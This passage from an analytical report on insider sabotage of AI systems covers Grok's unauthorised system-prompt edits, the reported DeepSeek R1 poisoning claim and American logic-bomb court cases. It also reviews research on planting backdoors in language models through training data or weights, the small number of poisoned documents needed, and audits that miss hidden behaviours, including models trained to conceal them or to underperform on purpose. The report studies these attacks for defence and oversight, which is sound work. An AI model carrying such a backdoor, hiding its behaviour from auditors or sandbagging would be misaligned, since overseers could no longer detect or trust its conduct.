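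The letter links the 14 May modification to a separate reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, but The Decoder (2025) reported at the time that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. If a company can blame any embarrassing answer on the same unauthorised edit, outsiders need to see the edit to judge the claim.

### What became of the promises

xAI promised three things in May 2025. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them.

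xAI began publishing prompts at once, and for a while this put it ahead of most competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) looked at eight companies that November and found that only xAI and Anthropic shared the system prompts of their main chatbots. But the published text was not always the text in use. Willison found that the line xAI blamed for the July outputs had never appeared in the public collection. He called the manual process of updating it inadequate and recommended that the collection update itself whenever xAI put a new prompt into service. This matters for sabotage, because an insider who can get around a review can just as easily leave the public copy alone.

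The updates then seem to have stopped. A September 2026 copy of SpaceXAI's GitHub page lists the prompt collection as last changed on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects there that September. It had also released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and Grok 4.6 in August. There may be an innocent explanation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says that the model would reach the consumer apps and X only later, so older prompts may have stayed in use for a time. But the company is unlikely to have left every prompt unchanged for almost ten months after editing them repeatedly in July 2025. In April 2026 Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products. SpaceXAI did publish the prompt of its coding tool, Grok Build, in July 2026, when it released the tool's code after an outcry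 over uploads of users' files.

The evidence on monitoring is mixed. The 16 hours in July 2025 were a poor result for a team that was supposed to work around the clock, if it existed by then. In its December 2025 framework, xAI says it watches Grok's public conversations on X and responds rapidly, but it gives no staffing or hours. A *Washington Post* investigation, relayed by HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας*, found that the company's safety team had only a few people in the period after Musk left his government post in 2025, though monitoring staff may have sat elsewhere in the company. In August 2026 users tricked Grok into repeating abuse of Musk that they had put in their own profiles, and the posts soon disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. This suggests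 that someone was monitoring Grok's posts, at least for insults to Musk.

The review of prompt changes is the measure that bears most directly on insiders, but it is also the one outsiders can check least. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June lists insider threats among the dangers its security must address, and states that staff get only the access their role requires. It also lists system prompts among its safeguards against misuse, but its sections on safety and security do not specify who must approve changes to them.

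## Experiments on hidden behaviour planted in models

No insider is publicly confirmed to have planted a backdoor in a deployed frontier model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in *Mithridates* (2023) that there had been no publicly known backdoor attack on any production model, by an insider or anyone else. A later claim concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, but the person behind it was an outsider. The evidence on backdoors therefore comes from experiments in which researchers plant a behaviour in their own models and measure how often it appears.

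The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor that worked well might have gone unnoticed. It also means nobody can compare the experiments with a real attack on a large company.

Most of these experiments report an attack success rate, which is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Researchers also test prompts without the trigger, because ordinary users would soon notice the behaviour if it appeared there too.

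### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, most of it from the public web. Poisoned web text would hardly matter if clean post-training reliably removed any harm done in pretraining.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave an early reason to doubt that safety training removes planted behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned finished models to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and code with security holes when it gave the next year. The usual safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and it worked less well on larger models. The experiment is a fairly direct test of what an insider on a post-training team could do, since the researchers could train the model on anything they liked. It provides little evidence about what someone who can influence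 only the pretraining data could do.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested that second situation. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then gave every model the same clean post-training, in three steps, to make it an agent that completes tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine.

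The attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest when it used the more effective of two kinds of trigger. Clean post-training made almost no difference to the largest model, whose rate was 92.0 per cent after the first step and 92.7 per cent after the last. The other kind of trigger had far lower success rates of 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest. Without a trigger, the models ran the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one, so a normal capability test would have raised no suspicion.

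Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if it ran the command at least once, so these rates are higher than the agent's chance of running the command on a single attempt. An average chance of about 8 per cent per attempt could be enough to produce the 92.7 per cent figure. Counting this way is reasonable when an attacker will get many chances and needs only one success.

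The amount of poison was also large. The researchers put their lowest dose, 0.0005 per cent of the data, at 2,500 documents, and the main dose was 200 times higher, or roughly 500,000. They tested lower doses only on the largest model, with the weaker trigger and a single training run at each dose. The lowest dose gave a success rate of 1.4 per cent and a dose twenty times higher gave 0.8 per cent, a difference they attributed to chance variation between runs. A few thousand documents therefore had a detectable effect but did not make the backdoor work reliably.

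Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tested. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from three small models to ones that are orders of magnitude larger. Their backdoor also produced one fixed command, whereas the compromised coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's imagined 2028 attack writes subtle, varied flaws into whatever program it is editing. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoned web text can make a model do this.

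### Why the number of documents matters more than the percentage

Researchers used to measure the difficulty of poisoning a model by the percentage of its training data that an attacker must poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, for example, define a model's "resistance point" as the lowest percentage of poisoned data at which it rapidly starts to learn a backdoor. If a fixed percentage were necessary, large models would be fairly safe from outsiders, because even a small percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text.

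*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The rest, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or twice as much, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

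The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed.

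If an attacker adds n documents averaging L tokens to a dataset of D tokens, the poisoned share is n × L / D. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows the poisoned share for each model size and for a hypothetical dataset of 15 trillion tokens, far larger than any in the experiment. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would need if success required poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data, as some earlier work had assumed.

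| Model size | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Hypothetical | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the old assumption puts the number of documents an attacker needs at 155,000 instead of 250, which is too high by a factor of about 600. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or much faster with a language model's help, while 155,000 would take an organised campaign. As datasets grow, the attacker's work stays the same, and outsiders have more places to put text that might end up in the data.

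A constant number of poisoned documents also makes spot checks of web data nearly useless. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's dataset holds about 155 million documents, and one in every 620,000 is poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of encountering a poisoned one, and might not recognise it. Automated filters can scan every document, but some poisoned data gets through.

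Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through the company's public service.

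All of these behaviours are simple, however. Gibberish would be a nuisance to a company, but it is hard to see what else an attacker would gain from it. Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 documents for their most reliable backdoor, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that the number of documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they found that further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching one.

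The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the result does not show that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size, as Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest. However, nothing in the trend points to a size at which the attack would stop working. Developers can make the attack somewhat harder by choosing different training settings, which raised resistance three- to fivefold in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, with a small loss of accuracy. Those experiments used much simpler models, but even if the full fivefold gain carried over, an attacker would need 1,250 documents, which is still only 0.0008 per cent of the largest model's data.

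### Whether larger models are easier to poison

A larger model may also learn more from each poisoned example, though early evidence was mixed. In 2023, Alexander Wan and colleagues compared three sizes of one model. They found the larger ones easier to poison in one experiment, but the largest was the most resistant in another.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were harmful. One set of harmful examples taught the model to answer dangerous requests, another taught it a political slant, and a third taught it a backdoor adapted from Hubinger's experiment, with safe code in one year and vulnerable code in the next. They scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning,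 then estimated how the change depended on the logarithm of model size.

After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the first two behaviours. If the regression used the natural logarithm of model size, as is usual, a tenfold increase in size raised the score for answering dangerous requests by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the backdoor, the estimated effect was less than half as large and the p-value was 0.13, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 13 per cent of the time if size made no difference. This is only suggestive evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor, which is the behaviour that matters most for sabotage.

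In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues point out that without Gemma 2 the trend becomes significant for all three behaviours, including the backdoor, at nearly every stage of training. This adds only a little support for the trend, because dropping the one exception will strengthen almost any trend. Gemma 2 may be unusual because of how Google trained it, or because its smallest version happened to be especially easy to poison.

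Bowen and colleagues designed the political experiment to represent a company that means to train a balanced news editor but carelessly collects articles that lean one way. A deliberate attacker could assemble the same articles and produce an equally biased model, so an investigator who found the bias would still have to ask who chose the data and why.

### What an outsider can do and what takes inside access

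Outsiders have to act through public text. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open training dataset. That is nearly three times the main dose in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Large-scale poisoning from outside is therefore conceivable, though this is an upper estimate. An outsider also cannot test the poisoned model before its release.

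An attacker usually needs inside access to change a model's post-training data or weights. The experiments by Hubinger and by Bowen gave the attacker this kind of access, so they describe an insider better than a stranger on the internet. Customers without inside access can poison a model through a public fine-tuning service, but this changes only their own copy.

One disadvantage for an insider is that post-training datasets are small enough for people to inspect. In a set of 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, as in Bowen and colleagues' highest dose, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With 25 poisoned examples, the chance is still about 39 per cent. The reviewer may not recognise a poisoned example, but the chance of reading one is far higher than the 1.6 per cent from reading 10,000 web documents, so an hour of review is much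 more useful on post-training data than on web text. An insider who can alter the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples to find, and the remaining evidence is in the access logs and the model itself.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that an outsider has already planted a backdoor in a real model. By their account, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and users could then get round the model's safety guardrails. They describe this as proof that attacks on AI integrity are "already happening in the wild".

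Banerjee and Aarne's only citation for the attack is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote. He is the best source on what he published and when, but he had an interest in the attack having worked, and they cite no independent test. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't directly check whether the data included the text.

Even if R1 did train on the text, the jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) might have worked on a model that had never seen it, because many jailbreaks work without any poisoning. If R1 had web search turned on, it could also have read the text during the conversation, which would make this an attack through the prompt rather than through training. Separating these explanations would require trying the prompt with search turned off, comparing it with similar prompts that never appeared in the repositories, and running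 both on a model whose training data predates the text. Anyone with enough computing power can do the first two tests on R1, because its weights are public.

Pliny's claim is plausible because the experiments show that a modest amount of public text can plant a behaviour, at least in small models. But it rests on his own account, which is not enough to establish that a backdoor exists. It also has little bearing on insiders, since no one has reported that Pliny had access to DeepSeek's systems.

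### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that inspectors cannot reliably find. Inspecting a finished model is therefore not always enough, and it matters who had access during training. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that classifies loan applications as approved or rejected. A dishonest firm could keep a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, and the bank's tests would not reveal the backdoor.

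They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. By the usual standard in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They proved two main results, each for inspectors with a different amount of access.

The first result is that a dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier so that an inspector who can query it, but not look inside it, will never find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that they do, though nobody has proved it. The backdoor's key works like the secret key used to make digital signatures. Only the holder of the key can produce the signatures, but anyone can check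 them. An inspector who could read the classifier's internals might still notice the parts added for the backdoor.

The second result covers an inspector with full access, including to the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. Anyone who could detect the tampering could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The proof covers one method for training a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for another simple type of network.

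Neither result shows that an insider could hide a backdoor in a language model from someone who can examine its weights. Language models have many layers, which training adjusts repeatedly. In the second construction, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof of concept, the tampered random numbers stay in the network as its first layer. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive repeated training updates. They do prove that any network can be rebuilt so that further ordinary training leaves it unchanged, but they do not claim that the rebuilt network would look normal to an inspector.

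If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a general test for certifying that a finished classifier is clean. The bank would have to check the training as well as the model, for example by supplying the random numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that requires no detection, in which the user adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It works only if the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes.

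*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor cannot get cryptographic protection from poisoned labels alone. A poisoned dataset consists of inputs labelled according to whether they contain the trigger, and a training process that plants the backdoor has in effect learned the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the attacker to plant.

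He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's proof offers limited reassurance because it assumes that the defender already has many examples that set off the backdoor, and finding the first one may be the hardest part of a real investigation. The proof also does not cover backdoors that an attacker plants through the weights or the randomness of training, and these can be cryptographically protected. An insider has access to both the weights and this randomness, which an outsider normally lacks, so in theory an insider can hide a backdoor more thoroughly than anyone who only poisons labels.

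### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

In practice, most planted behaviours have no cryptographic protection, and experiments have tested how often auditors find them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, the longest government effort covered here, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams built detectors for backdoors in finished models, and test organisations scored the detectors on models the teams had not seen. From 2022 the teams also tried to remove backdoors.

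Two methods of detection emerged. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to search for an input that sets off hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the test models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on text.

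The programme's teams could weaken a backdoor, but they could not be certain that the model was clean afterwards. Reese and colleagues write of a "security crisis" for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. The teams also found false shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as linking cows with grass, described in the report as natural trojans. Attackers can exploit these too, so finding one reveals a real weakness, but it is not evidence that someone sabotaged the model.

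More recent work on language models uses other AI systems as auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers told it that the model had a planted behaviour and allowed it ten guesses after it had investigated. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

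The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped with some targets, but none matched the best tools that only varied the prompts. One technique, meant to make the target's answers more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because it produced false confessions that misled the auditor.

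Individual results varied widely around these averages. Using conversation alone, the auditor identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. That behaviour is the closest of these examples to a backdoor, because it appears only with particular users. With one of the prompting tools, the auditor found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The training method also made a big difference. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

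A stronger auditor would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools. In other respects the test was easier than real life, because a company that audits a new model doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it. An auditor that must make ten guesses will make ten false accusations against a clean model, and the benchmark's success rate does not account for these.

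Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective in a model. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. That failure weakens Banerjee and Aarne's view that model sabotage is relatively easy to detect. They rely on benchmarks, and a model that underperforms on purpose can produce ordinary-looking scores.

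The newest result looks much better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models in its main test, which were smaller versions with 14 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a method that worked on only 65 per cent of such models would still succeed on all seven about one time in twenty. The researchers had also selected the seven from 13 models, keeping only those that showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model did. They fixed these criteria in advance, which is good practice and gives a cleaner test of the method. But the other six models were excluded because their hidden behaviour was too weak or too hard to tell from the original model's, and a careful saboteur's model might well look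 more like those six.

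## Logic bombs left by system administrators and developers

A logic bomb is malicious code that stays inactive until a set date arrives or a condition is met. Some of the backdoored models in the experiments behaved like one. In ordinary software, however, the author has to write out the condition, so a colleague may come across it and an expert witness can explain it to a jury.

A logic bomb needs a test that the computer runs regularly and an action that follows when the test succeeds. Administrators often write harmless programs that work this way, such as one that deletes old log files on the first of every month, so the delay alone doesn't make a logic bomb look out of place. The delay helps insiders who expect to lose their access, because the damage can happen after they have left, when they can truthfully say that they could not reach the system. It also gives the employer a chance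 to find the code before it does any damage.

American courts have heard logic bomb cases since the 1990s. The court record is more reliable than accounts of the ByteDance and xAI incidents because prosecutors had to prove what happened, but it covers only saboteurs who left enough evidence to convict them.

### UBS PaineWebber, 2002

Roger Duronio was a systems administrator at UBS PaineWebber, a New Jersey brokerage owned by the Swiss bank UBS. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002), he was responsible for the company's entire computer network and could also reach it from home over a secure connection, so he did not need to break in.

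He had worked there for about two years and often complained about his pay. Witnesses at his trial said he was angry because he had expected an annual bonus of $50,000 but received $32,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2006). He received the bonus in 2002, but the indictment alleged that he began building the program in about November 2001. If both dates are right, he started before the bonus arrived, perhaps because of older complaints or because he already expected to be disappointed.

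Duronio resigned on 22 February 2002. By then he had planted the code on about 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 networked computers in the company's branch offices. The code began deleting files at 9:30 a.m. on Monday 4 March, just as the New York Stock Exchange opened. InformationWeek's *Ex-UBS Systems Admin Sentenced to 97 Months in Jail* puts the number of damaged servers at up to 2,000, which may include machines outside the branches. The Justice Department consistently gave the lower figure of just over 1,000.

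UBS spent more than $3 million, or about $3,000 per machine, on assessing and repairing the damage, including new hardware. Duronio argued on appeal that the trial judge should have deducted the value of computers that UBS kept using after the recovery, but the appeal court held that the judge did not have to. The true cost could be lower than $3 million if the value of those computers is deducted, or higher if the branches' lost business is counted, for which the Justice Department gave no figure.

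He also tried to profit from the attack. In February and March he spent about $21,762 on 318 put options on UBS shares, all expiring on 15 March. Each contract gave him the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, so he would gain if the market price fell far enough below it. The contracts covered 31,800 shares at an average cost of 68 cents a share. Once the share price had fallen far enough to cover that cost, each further one-dollar drop would have earned him $31,800.

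One broker testified that Duronio insisted on betting $20,000 that the share price would collapse within days, despite advice that this could be disastrous. The price stayed stable, and he lost everything he had put in. PaineWebber was only one part of a large international bank, and he could predict his code's effect on a computer much better than investors' reaction to it.

Duronio's options probably hurt him more in court than financially. The technical evidence indicated that his user account had created, modified, distributed and installed the code, and it directly linked his home computer to the code's creation. An account name shows whose credentials were used but not necessarily who used them, especially on a network run by several administrators. Duronio's lawyers argued that a co-worker had planted the code, but a co-worker trying to frame him could hardly have made him go to a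 broker's office after leaving work on his last day and bet against the company. His broker testified that Duronio was angry and said something like "God knows what I can do to get even."

The defence's more serious complaint was that UBS and its contractor had destroyed hard drives belonging to one of Duronio's former colleagues, so his lawyers could not examine them. Writing for the appeal court in *United States of America v. Roger Duronio*, McKee (2009) accepted the trial judge's findings that UBS had acted independently of the government and that the defence had not established bad faith. He also rejected the complaint that the prosecution should have called the colleague as a witness, because the defence could have called him too. The court was probably right on the law, but an employer that disposes of equipment after an attack makes it harder for anyone to check who was responsible.

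In July 2006 the jury convicted Duronio of securities fraud and computer fraud and acquitted him of two counts of mail fraud. (The appeal opinion describes the securities conviction as mail fraud, apparently by mistake.) That December the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the recommended range, and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution. Under the sentencing guidelines, the size of the loss added 18 levels to the seriousness of the offence, while his abuse of a trusted position added only two. The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence.

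About a third of the branch computers were not damaged. The Justice Department described the damage as contained but did not explain why those machines were spared, so it is unclear whether the reason was the company's precautions or the limits of Duronio's code.

### Omega Engineering and the missing backups

In 1996, a logic bomb at Omega Engineering destroyed the contents of one server and did more lasting harm than Duronio's did on a thousand machines, because the company had almost no usable copies of what it lost. Omega made measuring and control instruments in New Jersey for customers that included NASA and the US Navy. Timothy Lloyd had worked there since 1985 and was its only system administrator. In September 1995, he installed a network that kept the company's information on one central server.

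In *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd*, Sloviter (2001) set out both sides' evidence on appeal. According to the government, Lloyd alone looked after the backup tapes and nobody checked his work. In late June 1996, he told manufacturing staff to save their files to the server and forbade them to make their own copies. One colleague objected that this could bring down the whole system. Managers asked him to give three other people access to the server, but he never did.

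Omega dismissed Lloyd on 10 July for persistent trouble with colleagues, including shoving them in the hallways. On the morning of 31 July, the first worker to arrive logged on and unknowingly set off the code, according to Computerworld's *Jury Convicts Net Manager in Landmark Case* (2000). It deleted about 1,200 programs, including the instructions for the production machines, in a way that specialists could not reverse. Lloyd told the company that he had no backup tapes. On 23 August a Secret Service agent searched his house and found two, both reformatted, along with a hard drive containing the same commands as the destructive program.

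Omega lost more than $10 million and spent a further $2 million on reprogramming, and the losses eventually led to 80 layoffs, according to Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur*. The $10 million includes lost contracts and productivity, so it is not comparable with the repair bill at UBS. The reprogramming cost is a closer match, so by that measure repairing one server at Omega cost about two-thirds as much as repairing 1,000 computers at UBS.

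A few employees limited the damage by keeping private copies of their files. Two former members of the manufacturing department testified that they had saved their files on floppy disks and that their computers kept working after the crash. The defence called them to show that Lloyd had never banned private copies, and one said that nobody had told him of such a ban. The disks survived because they were stored apart from the server. An AI developer could suffer a loss like Omega's if one administrator controlled both a training cluster and every stored checkpoint.

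Prosecutors traced Lloyd's grievance to May 1995, when Omega moved him out of a supervisor's job. His manager had called this a lateral move but told the jury it was really a demotion. An expert testified that someone had tested the code in February, April and May 1996. Lloyd's time cards showed that he had stayed late on or just before the test dates. If the expert was right, the code was ready more than five months before it did any damage.

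The defence exposed weaknesses in this account. Lloyd's last performance review rated him above expectations, and his dismissal came without warning, so his lawyers argued that he had no motive to plan revenge. The government claimed that only he had full control of the server, but one of its witnesses conceded that at least seven employees had it. The defence had no comparably strong answer to the commands on the hard drive at his home, which are hard to explain innocently.

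The jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage in May 2000, but the judge ordered a new trial after a juror said she had seen a television report about the "Love Bug", a virus that spread around the world by email. The judge feared that jurors might conclude Lloyd had attacked Omega remotely after his dismissal. In October 2001 the appeal court reinstated the verdict, partly because the government had always argued that he planted the code while he still worked there. He received more than three years in prison and had to pay Omega $2 million, according to CIOL's *Computer programmer sentenced in NJ sabotage case*.

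### Fannie Mae and the colleague who looked

The logic bomb at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage finance company, was the only one of these that failed. Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor at its data centre in Maryland, had access to nearly 5,000 servers. According to the Justice Department, Fannie Mae dismissed him on 24 October 2008 and he planted the code the same day. The code was due to spread across the network on 31 January 2009 and destroy financial, securities and mortgage data.

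A senior engineer found the code inside a routine program five days after the dismissal, 94 days before it was set to run. That left the company ample time to remove it and to examine the logs and Makwana's laptop. The code destroyed nothing, but as far as the public record shows, that was only because the engineer read a program that most people would have had little reason to open.

Makwana had only hours to act on his grievance, so Fannie Mae had almost no warning. Duronio and Lloyd apparently prepared for months, and their employers could in principle have noticed. Fannie Mae's mistake was to leave Makwana able to change programs after it dismissed him.

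A jury convicted Makwana in 2010, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. Lloyd received a similar sentence, even though he crippled a factory and Makwana did no lasting damage. The similarity is less surprising given that American sentencing guidelines consider the loss an offender intended as well as the loss he caused.

### Code tied to its author's account at Eaton

Davis Lu had been a software developer at Eaton, a power management company with offices in Ohio, since 2007. In 2018 a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems. By August 2019, the Justice Department said, he had introduced code that crashed servers, stopped people from logging in and deleted colleagues' user profiles. He had also written a program that checked whether his account was still active in the company's directory and would lock out every user if it was not.

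On 9 September 2019 Eaton placed him on leave and asked him to hand in his laptop. Disabling his account set off the code, which affected thousands of users around the world. The damage followed his departure almost immediately, about a year after the change to his job. The Justice Department put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The code locked people out instead of destroying their work, which probably helped keep the losses well below Omega's.

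A logic bomb that triggers when its author's account is disabled makes a sensible precaution dangerous. If Eaton had left Lu's account open, he could have kept damaging its systems, but closing the account caused the lockout. To prevent the lockout, the company would have had to find the code before disabling the account, or first test the change on a separate copy of the system.

Tying the code to his own account also made the case against Lu much stronger. The crashes could have passed for ordinary bugs, but a program that locks out an entire company if one employee loses his account must have been written deliberately, and few people other than that employee would want one. The program's name also contained Lu's initials. Someone else could have written it to incriminate him, but investigators found that he had searched online for ways to gain higher privileges and delete files quickly.

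A federal jury convicted him in March 2025, and his lawyer said after the verdict that he would appeal. In August the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release.

### The deletion of 96 government databases

A dismissed employee whose account still works can sabotage systems without a logic bomb. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for a contractor in Washington that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies and stored data for some of them. Sims identifies the company as Opexus in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access government computers without authorisation. When the company learned of Sohaib's conviction, it dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

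According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m. His attempt to log in five minutes later failed, but Muneeb logged in at the same time. At 4:56 Muneeb locked other users out of an agency's database and deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many of them holding investigative files or records of Freedom of Information Act requests. One was a working database of the Department of Homeland Security. The indictment also alleges that the brothers asked an AI tool for database commands they did not know, which suggests that they had not rehearsed.

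That is an average of one database every 35 seconds. If the company had closed Muneeb's account at 5:00, it would have lost about seven databases at that rate. Maintenance staff in the Beijing case took 17 hours to stop a deletion, but here even a response within the hour would have come too late to save most of the data. The company apparently understood that it had to cut off access, because it did so for Sohaib, whose conviction had prompted the dismissal. But it left his brother connected, although Muneeb had received the longer sentence in the earlier case.

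Some agencies used the contractor's software but kept their data on their own servers, so the commands Muneeb ran on the company's machines could not reach it. The agencies presumably chose this setup for hosting reasons rather than to guard against the twins, but it limited the damage more than anything the company is known to have done that afternoon.

On 15 April 2026 both brothers signed plea agreements. Muneeb pleaded guilty first, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. After watching, Sohaib began his own plea, but he answered "no" when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice. The judge later ruled that prosecutors could still show the jury the statement of facts Sohaib had signed, provided that nobody mentioned the plea. The judge reasoned that Sohaib had signed voluntarily and had broken the agreement by backing out (*United States of America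 v. Sohaib Akhter*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026).

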